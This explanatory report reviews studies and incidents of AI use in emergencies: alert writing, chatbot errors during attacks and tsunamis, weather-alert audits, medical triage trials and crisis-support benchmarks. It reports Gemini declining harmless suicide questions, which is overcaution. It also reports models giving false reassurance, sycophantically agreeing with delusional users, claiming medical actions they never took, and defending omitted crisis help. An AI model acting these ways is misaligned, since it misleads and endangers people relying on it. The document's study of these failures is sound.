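In a frightening situation, people may trust a machine too much. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* reports on a virtual reality study led by the University of California, Merced. Nearly three in five participants followed an AI robot into mortal danger in a burning building, even after watching it get lost and admit mistakes. The participants knew the fire couldn't hurt them, and following a robot is different from obeying a text message. Even so, the result is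 a reason not to count on people to notice and reject bad advice.

### What emergency agencies use

Most emergency agencies forbid their staff to use generative AI, according to *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026), a report for the environmental news site Grist. But Laura Myers, an emergency management expert at the University of Alabama, and most of her peers believe state and local departments already use it widely. Hundreds of companies sell AI tools for tasks such as assessing flood damage and coordinating supplies. Writing to the public is among the uses that interest officials most.

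AI-written warnings are attractive partly because officials often write poor ones. Sutton told Congress that only 8.5% of American phone alerts from 2012 to 2022 contained all five elements of a good warning. Many agencies still send alerts of 90 characters, although phones can now display 360. An AI system could therefore write more complete alerts than many agencies do now, even if it made mistakes.

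Officials also have simpler tools than AI for writing alerts. FEMA paid $2.8 million for the Message Design Dashboard, which helps them compose 90- and 360-character alerts, as Nolan (2025) reports in *UAlbany Researchers Develop FEMA Dashboard to Support Emergency Alert Messaging*. The software takes the writer through the necessary contents in order, and Sutton's team has trained more than 500 emergency managers to use it. In an experiment by Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, alerts in a standard format gave people a better understanding of the danger and more confidence that they could act than other alerts did, including complete alerts in the usual style. A standard format is also less likely than a language model to introduce a shelter that doesn't exist.

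The Austin team was building a chatbot to give emergency advice in several languages, and in September 2025 it still needed the city's approval. Regional variations and words with no English equivalent had caused frequent translation problems. In a pilot project elsewhere, described in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026), municipal staff asked who would be responsible for a wrong recommendation. The project responded by recording the time, model version and data sources for every recommendation, and staff rated their trust at 4.4 out of 5. These records help investigators trace mistakes, but someone still has to catch them before an alert goes out.

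### Marking a wildfire alert

An invented example shows what that person should look for. A wildfire is approaching the town of Pine Creek, and a model drafts this alert:

"EVACUATION WARNING: An extreme fire event is affecting parts of Alder County. Residents should move to Set Status, remain vigilant and follow official guidance."

The draft sounds official, but it would leave most readers unsure what to do. An official rewrites it:

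"Alder County Sheriff: A wildfire is moving south toward Pine Creek and could reach homes north of Mill Road by 6 pm. If you are north of Mill Road, leave now. Drive south on Route 9 to Alder High School. Canyon Road is closed. If you are south of Mill Road, you do not need to leave now. The next update will be at 5 pm."

| Element | First draft | Rewritten alert |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Missing | Alder County Sheriff |
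| Hazard | Vague: "fire event" | A wildfire that could reach homes |
| Place | Vague: "parts of Alder County" | North of Mill Road |
| Time | Missing | Could arrive by 6 pm; leave now |
| What to do | Unclear: "Set Status" | Drive south on Route 9 to the school |

The rewritten alert has 306 characters, so it fits on a phone. Its plain wording matters as much as its completeness. Sutton and her colleagues found that many people couldn't tell whether "evacuation warning" and "evacuation order" meant to prepare to leave or to leave at once. *The Impact of Hazard Naming in Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Walpole and colleagues, 2025) found that naming the hazard improved understanding and, in wildfires, made people more confident about taking difficult action.

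However, the table shows only whether the alert is complete. If the fire had already crossed Route 9, the rewritten alert would still have all five elements but would send people into the fire. A model can write the better version only if someone gives it the fire's position, the open roads and the location of the shelter. Without those facts, a model asked for a more specific alert may make them up.

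### Chatbots during real emergencies

People also ask chatbots what is happening, often before anyone has established the facts. On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and a bystander named Ahmed al Ahmed wrestled a gun from one of them. The chatbot Grok told a user that a video of al Ahmed taking the gun was an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. In other replies, it misidentified al Ahmed in a photograph as an Israeli hostage and named the bystander who took the gun as "Edward Crabtree", an invented man from a fake news site. Grok later corrected some of these replies and named al Ahmed.

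In the first hours after an attack, the most specific search result may be a false report. A chatbot can avoid repeating it by saying that nobody has confirmed the name. The model showed similar care in the experiments after the Trump shooting.

False information can also make a danger seem smaller. On 29 July 2025, phones around the Pacific received tsunami alerts. AI-generated videos of enormous waves, which could frighten people who were already safe, soon drew millions of views (Beaty, 2025, *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*). Grok told some users that Hawaii's tsunami warning had been cancelled when it was still in force, an error that could send people back to the shore. Officials downgraded the warning to an advisory later that night.

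In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast, and published it. A meteorologist noticed that it was wrong and called Myers, who told Bittle that the manager had wanted people to focus on the risk in his county. The chatbot "did what he wanted it to do", she said, but the result was not meteorologically accurate. The graphic may well have been persuasive, which would have made the error worse, and people have less reason to doubt a false claim when it comes from an emergency manager. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) describes rumours that already spread too fast for emergency managers to keep up with.

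An institution can also cause offence with a message that contains hardly any facts. In February 2023, after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed its students about looking after one another. A line at the end credited ChatGPT with the wording. The email also referred to "shootings" in Michigan, although there had been only one. Students objected to receiving condolences from a machine. The office apologised the next day, calling the use of ChatGPT "poor judgment", and two of its officials stepped back from their duties while the college reviewed the incident. The email's main failing was insincerity, since it gave no safety advice that could have put anyone in danger. Experiments on emotional support separately test how much an AI label changes how a message feels.

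These cases don't show how often chatbots are wrong, because nobody has counted the correct answers. People also have little reason to share screenshots of correct answers. Grok's mistakes are especially easy to find because it replies in public on the social network X, while most conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are private. Comparing companies using news reports would therefore be unfair to Grok, though its errors were real and many people could see them.

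### An audit of missed weather alerts

Estimating an error rate requires asking a model about a known set of emergencies and checking every answer. Fadurudeen (2026) did this in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* after a model made a mistake during a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona. Fadurudeen was comparing a weather assistant with a version that had no access to official alerts. That version responded that there were no active alerts, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

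For four days in October 2026, a computer recorded real alerts from the service, along with the weather at the time. Fadurudeen then replayed 69 situations with an alert and 32 without one to several versions of the assistant, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fadurudeen read every response to the alert cases and counted it as false reassurance if it denied the alert or implied there was no danger.

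| Version | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm on a quiet day | Moderate or higher alarm on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts and full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts and basic instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| No alerts, basic instructions | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| No alerts, told to admit this | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |

The assistant gave false reassurance in 38% of cases without the alerts and in none with them. The false reassurance was always implied. The assistant described calm weather or said there was no immediate threat, but never repeated the outright denial from Tucson.

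Telling the model to say that it couldn't see alerts, and to direct people to official sources, did not make up for the missing information. The model said it couldn't see alerts in only 12 of 69 responses, and it gave false reassurance in 31, up from 26 without the instruction. That increase could be due to chance, but there is no evidence in the data that the instruction helped.

The model raised unnecessary alarm even when it had access to alerts. With basic instructions, it did so on 28 of the 32 quiet days, though nearly always at the lowest level. Adding one sentence telling it to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency cut this to 10 days. The full instructions cut it to zero, so other parts of them must also have helped.

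The 38% figure applies to a narrow set of conditions. Only nine of the 69 cases involved alerts the weather service classed as severe, and none was in its highest class. Many concerned coastal conditions, minor flooding or air quality, where a calm answer is a smaller mistake than in a tornado. The recording computer was also in sleep mode for 77% of the four days, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings. A chatbot with web search might find either the official alert or a rumour.

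One weakness is that Fadurudeen both built the assistant and was the only person to label its responses. Fadurudeen first counted six of the 66 responses from the full version as false reassurance, then wrote more detailed categories. The count fell to zero because those six responses had played down the alert or handled it correctly without denying it. The paper reports this change, and others can check it against the released responses. Even with the original count of six, the gap between the versions with and without alerts would still be large.

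An automatic check for telltale phrases found only four of the 57 false reassurances, which made the instruction to admit that alerts were missing look effective. As with the Bulgarian warnings, a person had to read the messages to find the problem.

Test alerts can also mislead an assistant. The weather service sends test messages, and an early version of Fadurudeen's collection contained ten tsunami warnings that were all tests. The assistant's software had no filter for them and could have presented one to a user as real. The CrisiText team also found that most archived earthquake alerts were tests, so it used a model to generate fictional earthquakes instead. Official alerts have a status field that separates tests from real warnings, so software can remove the tests before passing alerts to a language model.

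## Experiments on urgent medical advice

A chatbot asked about a bad headache usually knows only what the person types, whereas a weather assistant can look up an official alert. The chatbot still has to advise how soon the person needs care, which doctors call triage. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the condition needs, and over-triage means advising more. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' triage advice, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% (about 13% of all adults) said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

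### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested whether chatbots help people decide what level of care to seek. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios in which someone falls ill, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering.

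Between August and October 2024, 1,298 British adults imagined themselves as the patient in one or two of the scenarios. They chose among self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 answers.

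The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers named a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users' answers named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's would have too. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that doctors would want to rule out first.

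The chatbots made no detectable difference to the level of care people chose. About 43% of answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

The scoring for identifying conditions probably exaggerates the difference between models alone and people using them. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that listed more possibilities had more chances of a match. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The difference was much smaller for the level of care, where everyone gave one answer. Someone deciding whether to go to hospital needs the right level of care more than the right diagnosis, but the models alone chose the right level only 56.3% of the time on average, even when given the whole scenario.

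The comparison was also demanding, because the NHS website is a good source. A chatbot that helps people only as much as the website does could still be useful to someone with no other help.

### What people left out and what they ignored

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see where they went wrong. In 16, the person's first message left out some of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

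Patients often don't know which details matter, so doctors ask about them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched their final diagnosis. The chatbots in the Oxford experiment mostly left participants to decide what to mention.

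A single missing detail could change the advice. Two participants given a scenario about bleeding around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had started suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is an important sign of this kind of bleed, which partly justifies the different advice. But the other symptoms also fit meningitis, and GPT-4o could have asked when the headache began.

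Participants sometimes narrowed the conversation themselves with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" Two models gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the person supplied more details. In one conversation, a model recommended an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number to someone in Britain.

When a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the relevant suggestions. One participant trusted an answer because the AI "seemed pretty confident".

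The form of a reply can also make good advice hard to find. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy." The reply combines general medical advice with emergency warnings and puts the questions the user needs to answer at the very end, which a dizzy person may never reach.

Thirty conversations are enough to reveal these problems but too few to estimate how common each one is. The three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to know more medicine but leave open whether that knowledge would help users.

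### How ChatGPT Health judged emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team from the Mount Sinai health system in New York began testing it on written cases, with no human participants. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), therefore evaluates the chatbot's advice, not what people would do with it. According to the study's log, the chatbot was running a small GPT-5 model.

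The team built the cases as follows:

1. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, based on published medical guidelines.
2. Each scenario had one version with objective data, such as vital signs and blood tests, and another with only symptoms and history. That made 60 cases.
3. Three doctors independently assigned each case to one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Half of the cases had one right answer and half had two acceptable ones.
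4. The researchers made 16 variants of each case by changing the patient's race and gender, adding or removing an obstacle to getting care, and adding or removing a remark that could sway the chatbot's judgement.

This gave 960 prompts. Each told ChatGPT Health to choose one of the four levels, using only the information in the message, even if it would normally ask a question first.

ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than was needed in 33 of the 64 emergency prompts (51.6%). It also sent people to a doctor in 64.8% of prompts where they could safely have stayed at home, though never to the emergency department, according to Healthcare Brew (2026).

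The emergency figure covers only two illnesses, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers also tested stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of these patients to the emergency department. Combining the two sets would lower the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

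The chatbot's explanations show what went wrong in the asthma cases. One patient still had trouble breathing after using an inhaler four times, and had low oxygen and rising carbon dioxide in the blood. ChatGPT Health recognised that the attack needed prompt treatment, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises emergencies with classic symptoms but can miss those where the danger depends on how the illness is likely to progress. This explanation fits their results, but it rests on only two illnesses.

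### When a relative plays the symptoms down

Some prompts included what the researchers call an anchor, a remark in which friends or family minimised the patient's symptoms (Digital Health Insights, 2026). In the cases with two acceptable answers, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of prompts with the anchor and 3.3% of those without it. After adjustment for differences between the cases, the odds ratio for a shift was 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6).

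These shifts rarely led to advice that was not urgent enough. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Only three of all 480 answers to these cases fell below the range that the doctors accepted, so at least 18 of the 21 shifts towards less urgent care ended at a level the doctors considered reasonable.

In the urgent cases with only one right answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged slightly less often with the relative's remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment provides good evidence that a relative's opinion can change a close decision, but little evidence that it makes ChatGPT Health miss clear emergencies. The remark came in the first message, so the experiment did not test whether the model gives way when a user keeps objecting.

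### OpenAI's reply and a test of the method

OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company added that ChatGPT Health is meant to ask follow-up questions over several turns, that only a limited number of users had access, and that OpenAI was still improving the system before a wider release. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior researcher, replied that people will use such a tool for triage whatever its maker intends. His team also argued that real patients would give less organised information than the written cases did, so the chatbot was unlikely to do better with them.

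In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the testing method affected the results. They gave the basic variant of all 60 cases to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also rewrote the cases as a patient might describe them, without changing the facts, and let the models answer either in their own words or with one letter.

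| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right on all 60 cases | Under-triage on the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original format, with a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Own words | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Own words | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The overall scores hardly changed, but the emergency rate tripled from the first row to the last. Every miss in the last row was advice to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told patients to check their glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the results were high or they couldn't check. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded these answers. They counted same-day advice as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" because the scale had no level for "today".

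Letter answers don't always look safer than answers in a model's own words. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in only 4 of 25 letter answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, but each recommended it in all 25 answers written in its own words. The first version of the paper concluded from such results that natural conversation corrects triage errors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew that general claim after the second experiment.

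But format doesn't explain everything. When the asthma case included the blood tests and oxygen levels, the six newer models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs with the original prompt. ChatGPT Health had missed this emergency in 13 of 16 variants, including the basic one. This suggests that the product Ramaswamy and colleagues tested in January had a real weakness that some stronger models didn't share. Without those measurements, the newer models also chose less urgent care in 8 of 12 runs. A doctor who checked some of the answers thought less urgent care was defensible for asthma, so the dispute is partly about medicine rather than AI.

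Same-day advice with clear conditions may be good triage if the patient checks their glucose level and returns to the chat, but it's less safe if they read "get seen today" and wait until evening. Neither study shows which patients would do, because the models got only one message and no patient had to act on the advice.

Other tests with written cases disagree about whether models advise too much or too little urgency, so models cannot be assumed to err on the side of caution. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, 88% of the models' errors were towards too much urgency. With the ordinary prompt, the models caught the emergencies every time, but the test included only two emergency cases. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* found that a general-purpose model repeatedly gave advice that was not urgent enough when warning symptoms were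 described in Japanese.

### Chatbots that ask questions first

If people leave out important symptoms, the chatbot could ask about them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with Google's ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a version the researchers had adapted to ask for missing details, in random order. Participants found the adapted version more helpful and better suited to their situation, and they valued its questions even when these delayed the answer. The researchers measured preferences but not accuracy, so the preferred system could still have given wrong answers.

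*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a larger Google trial, measured accuracy. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five chatbots between June 2025 and April 2026. Users led the conversation with the basic version, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other four chatbots asked for more information, using either a doctor's usual list of questions or their own.

For participants who later reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. The four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the basic one, and each of the four outperformed it. Versions given a doctor's list of questions were right 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Instructing a chatbot to keep asking questions apparently works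 without a fixed script.

This is good evidence that interviewing reduces the first problem in the Oxford trial, missing information. It provides little evidence about the second, people not using the advice they receive, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list rather than the user's conclusion. They also measured diagnosis rather than urgency, so a list containing both a migraine and a brain bleed could score as correct even if the chatbot didn't tell the user to call an ambulance.

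The chatbot's suggestions were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. But the doctors couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone, so the comparison tested only part of a doctor's work.

Two studies set closer to a clinic also didn't test whether AI advice leads people to seek care soon enough. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) had Google's AMIE system interview patients before urgent care appointments. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and the human supervisors watching in real time never had to stop a conversation for safety. However, the study had no comparison group, and the patients had already decided to seek care. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), clinicians rated more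 than 90% of sessions as medically safe, both with an agent that helped people prepare for an appointment and in the control group. Those ratings are reassuring about the content of the advice.

Xi (2026), in the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises research by Cotte and colleagues that looked at the care people sought. After using an AI symptom-assessment platform, patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. The platform is a dedicated symptom checker, so the result may not apply to general chatbots. Before-and-after changes are also weaker evidence than a randomised comparison with people who didn't use the tool.

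The strongest recent models seem better at recognising emergencies. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested ten models in more than 12,000 conversations. The weakest sometimes claimed to have taken medical actions they hadn't taken, or left out crisis resources in mental-health emergencies. The best reliably escalated clear emergencies but still fell short on triage, the skill on which the models differed most.

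It is still unclear whether the gap between models and their users has narrowed. Interviewing produces better diagnoses, and newer models catch an asthma emergency that ChatGPT Health missed. But none of these studies repeats the Oxford comparison by giving members of the public a 2026 model and checking whether they choose the right level of care more often than a control group.

### Medical knowledge and advice that people can use

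High scores on medical exams don't show that a model can advise patients well. Bean and colleagues gave their three models 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, on the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions, but fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer to the matching scenario. Exam questions include the relevant facts, so they don't test whether a model can get those facts from a patient. They also don't test whether it can persuade anyone to go to hospital.

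Simulated patients were not much better at predicting how real participants would do. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice the rate of real participants. How well it did on a scenario was also unrelated to how well they did. A language model playing a patient may describe symptoms more completely than a person would, and it doesn't have a person's reasons to avoid a night in an emergency department.

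An invented example shows why these later steps matter. Suppose 1,000 people need emergency care and won't go unless a chatbot advises it. 60% mention the decisive symptom, the chatbot gives the right advice to 95% of those, and 60% of the people it advises go. Then 342 people go to hospital. Perfect medical knowledge would raise the number to 360. If the chatbot instead asked better questions, so that 90% mentioned the symptom, the number would rise to 513 with no improvement in its medical knowledge.

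Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose tests in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance, so a model can ask questions before it gives advice. This would be a fair and cheap way to measure how well a model interviews patients, but a scripted patient can't misunderstand the advice or decide to wait until morning. Even the Oxford participants were comfortable at home and were paid £2.25 to imagine someone else's symptoms. A person who actually has chest pain may describe it less clearly, or take a warning more seriously because the danger is real.

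## Evidence on reassuring people in distress

Someone who is grieving, panicking or thinking about suicide may need help as urgently as a person with chest pain, but often wants somebody to listen first. Chatbots are good at writing replies that sound as if somebody has listened, but they have done less well in tests of whether those replies would help keep a person safe.

### How people rate a chatbot's compassion

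Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht ran four experiments with 556 people, first described in a preprint, *The Kindness Machine*, and published in *Communications Psychology* in 2025. Participants read short accounts of good and bad personal experiences, each with replies written by ChatGPT and by people. They rated the replies for compassion and chose the one they preferred. The human writers were a strong comparison group because the researchers picked people who were good at the task for the first experiment and used trained crisis responders in a later one.

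ChatGPT's replies did better than human replies in every comparison. Participants rated the AI's replies 16% more compassionate on average and preferred them 68% of the time, according to Live Science's *People find AI more compassionate than mental health experts, study finds*. They still preferred the AI's replies when the researchers told them who had written each one.

These raters were observers, like the spectators in the debate experiments, and judged replies to somebody else's troubles. Crisis responders normally ask questions and listen to the answers, but here they had to write a single reply. The researchers limit their conclusion to "brief, written contexts", as quoted in HR Reporter's *AI responses can be more compassionate than human ones*.

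Part of the chatbot's advantage may be stamina, since an AI will answer at any hour, at length, for as long as the person wants. Ovsyannikova told Live Science that human responders are prone to fatigue and burnout, and the psychologist Desmond Ong makes a similar point in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

### The same words with a different label

Vanderbilt students objected to condolences credited to ChatGPT. Rubin and colleagues tested that kind of reaction in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), which reports nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote the replies, as in Tomaino's experiments, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Participants who thought a person had written the replies rated them as more empathic and supportive.

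Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that participants also felt much less positive about a supposedly human reply if they merely suspected an AI had helped write or edit it. Some were willing to wait days or weeks for a person to answer rather than get an immediate reply from a chatbot.

This is compatible with the experiment in which people knowingly preferred ChatGPT, because the two compare different things. Suppose readers who don't know the author rate an AI's reply 75 out of 100 and a crisis responder's reply 65, and an AI label lowers a reply's rating by six points. The labelled AI reply would still score higher than the responder's, 69 to 65, but lower than the same AI text labelled as human, which would score 75. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Ong and colleagues, describes these as two opposing effects and adds that people often still prefer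 human empathy when they can choose.

Being willing to wait weeks for a human reply doesn't help someone in crisis. Late at night, the choice may be between a chatbot and nobody, and neither set of experiments compared the two.

### Feeling heard and being safer

A compassion rating measures how a reply feels to read, but safety depends on what happens next, such as whether the person tells somebody, gets through the night or accepts treatment. A reply can therefore seem compassionate without making the person safer. Suppose someone writes, "Everyone would be better off without me." One reply says that this sounds exhausting and that anybody carrying so much would feel the same. Another says that it sounds exhausting, asks directly whether the person is thinking about suicide and whether they are safe right now, and suggests calling a crisis line (988 in the United States) or a friend who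 could come over. A reader might find the first reply warmer, but it leaves the person without help and comes close to agreeing with them.

Feeling heard still matters, because people who feel judged may stop talking before anyone learns how much danger they are in. The CDC's six principles for emergency messages include expressing empathy and giving people something useful to do. A chatbot that offers only empathy provides the part people notice but gives them nothing to act on, and it may even make it easier for them to put off talking to anyone else.

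The risk is greater when a model is sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Agreement is dangerous when the user believes that a neighbour is sending coded threats or that nothing will ever improve, even though agreement usually feels supportive.

### Early tests with suicidal and delusional messages

In the 2025 study *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues had 13 clinicians grade 30 questions about suicide by how risky a direct answer would be, then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics, and never directly answered the very-high-risk ones. They were inconsistent on the questions in between, where a person's intention is hardest to judge.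 Gemini was less willing to answer and often declined even harmless questions.

Moore and colleagues tested less obvious signals in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. In one message, a person says they just lost their job, then asks a factual question that is innocent by itself but worrying in that context. Some chatbots offered sympathy about the job and then answered the question, failing to connect the two. Others went along with delusional statements, probably because of sycophancy, the researchers thought.

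Both teams tested models that companies have since replaced, and their messages were short. They mainly judged whether a chatbot said something it shouldn't have, rather than whether it helped, which became the main question in the 2026 tests.

### Twenty-five models and 718 crises

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on conversations about suicide and self-harm. The researchers work at Scale AI, which produces data for training and testing models. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations covering 23 kinds of situation, from first suicidal thoughts to the period after an attempt. They used imperfect grammar and everyday wording, and in some conversations only hinted at the distress.

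Each conversation has its own marking scheme, with about ten yes-or-no criteria. A clinician weighted each criterion from 1 to 20 by its importance in that situation. A model's score is the share of the total weight that its final reply earns. For example, the criteria might be asking about immediate danger (20), naming a crisis line (15), acknowledging the person's pain (10) and not lecturing (5). A kind reply that only acknowledges the pain and avoids lecturing would score 15 ÷ 50 = 30%. Naming a crisis line as well would raise the score to 60%.

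Three AI models judged every criterion, and the majority verdict counted. To check the AI judges, three clinicians marked the replies to 75 of the conversations. The AI panel's agreement with individual clinicians was 0.73, and the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A second panel of entirely different judges ranked the 25 models almost identically. So the panel applied the criteria about as consistently as people did, but the overall score was only weakly related to clinicians' overall opinion of a reply.

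The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, came last with 41.2%, mostly because it often failed to detect the crisis.

| Part of crisis support | Median model | Best result by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Not moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
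| Pointing to practical help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models did best at avoiding harmful actions and worst when they had to act. Several met more than 85% of the criteria for compassion but less than half of those for de-escalation (making a dangerous moment less intense). Rein and colleagues call this pattern "warmth without intervention", and compassion ratings alone would not show it.

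The result for disclaimers is less worrying than it looks, because the clinicians agreed poorly on whether a reply contained an adequate disclaimer. The disclaimer criterion also appeared in every marking scheme because a language model had drafted the schemes from a fixed list of headings. Clinicians rewrote nearly 90% of the model's criteria and added 1,731 of their own, but they kept the headings.

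The models met every recognition criterion in about two-thirds of conversations. In 35.3% of those, the reply left out at least one of the resources the clinician had asked for. When the researchers read 200 of these incomplete conversations, 94.5% offered some route to a human being and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Most of the shortfall was advice that was too general for the situation. But 5.5% offered nothing, which is about one in 50 of the conversations in which a model had fully recognised the crisis. A similar rate in a popular chatbot would affect many people.

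Longer replies have more chances to meet the scoring criteria. Muse Spark 1.2's replies had a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and statistically adjusting for length dropped the model from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since naming a service or making a safety plan takes words. But the scoring does not penalize replies that a panicking person would never finish, and a calm reader needs about three minutes to read 747 words.

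The researchers also scored sample replies that clinicians had approved, which earned 98.7%. The clinicians could see the marking scheme, so the score shows that a reply can meet the criteria, but not how a counsellor would score without seeing the scheme. No experiment has yet given human counsellors the same test.

### Why a model leaves the help out

A model might omit a crisis line because it can't recognise when one is needed, or because its training favours replies without one. Rein and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by pairing a reply that failed a criterion with one that met it, then asking the model that wrote the failed reply which was the better message to send. In a second version, they showed the model the criterion and asked which reply met it.

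For 85% of the lost weight, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but didn't consider it the better message. For only 4%, the model couldn't tell the replies apart. When the missing element was practical help, the models explicitly defended leaving it out in 39% of their explanations. The models therefore seem mostly to have a different standard from the clinicians, though they may also partly prefer their own style. They chose the alternative reply 10% of the time when a clinician had written it and 34% of the time when another model had.

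The clinicians may not always be right. A hotline number in every reply can feel dismissive, and Platformer notes that people can easily ignore such messages. But the models seemed hardly more thorough when the danger was greater, which counts against their judgement. Their average score was 70.0% when the person was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the person was already acting.

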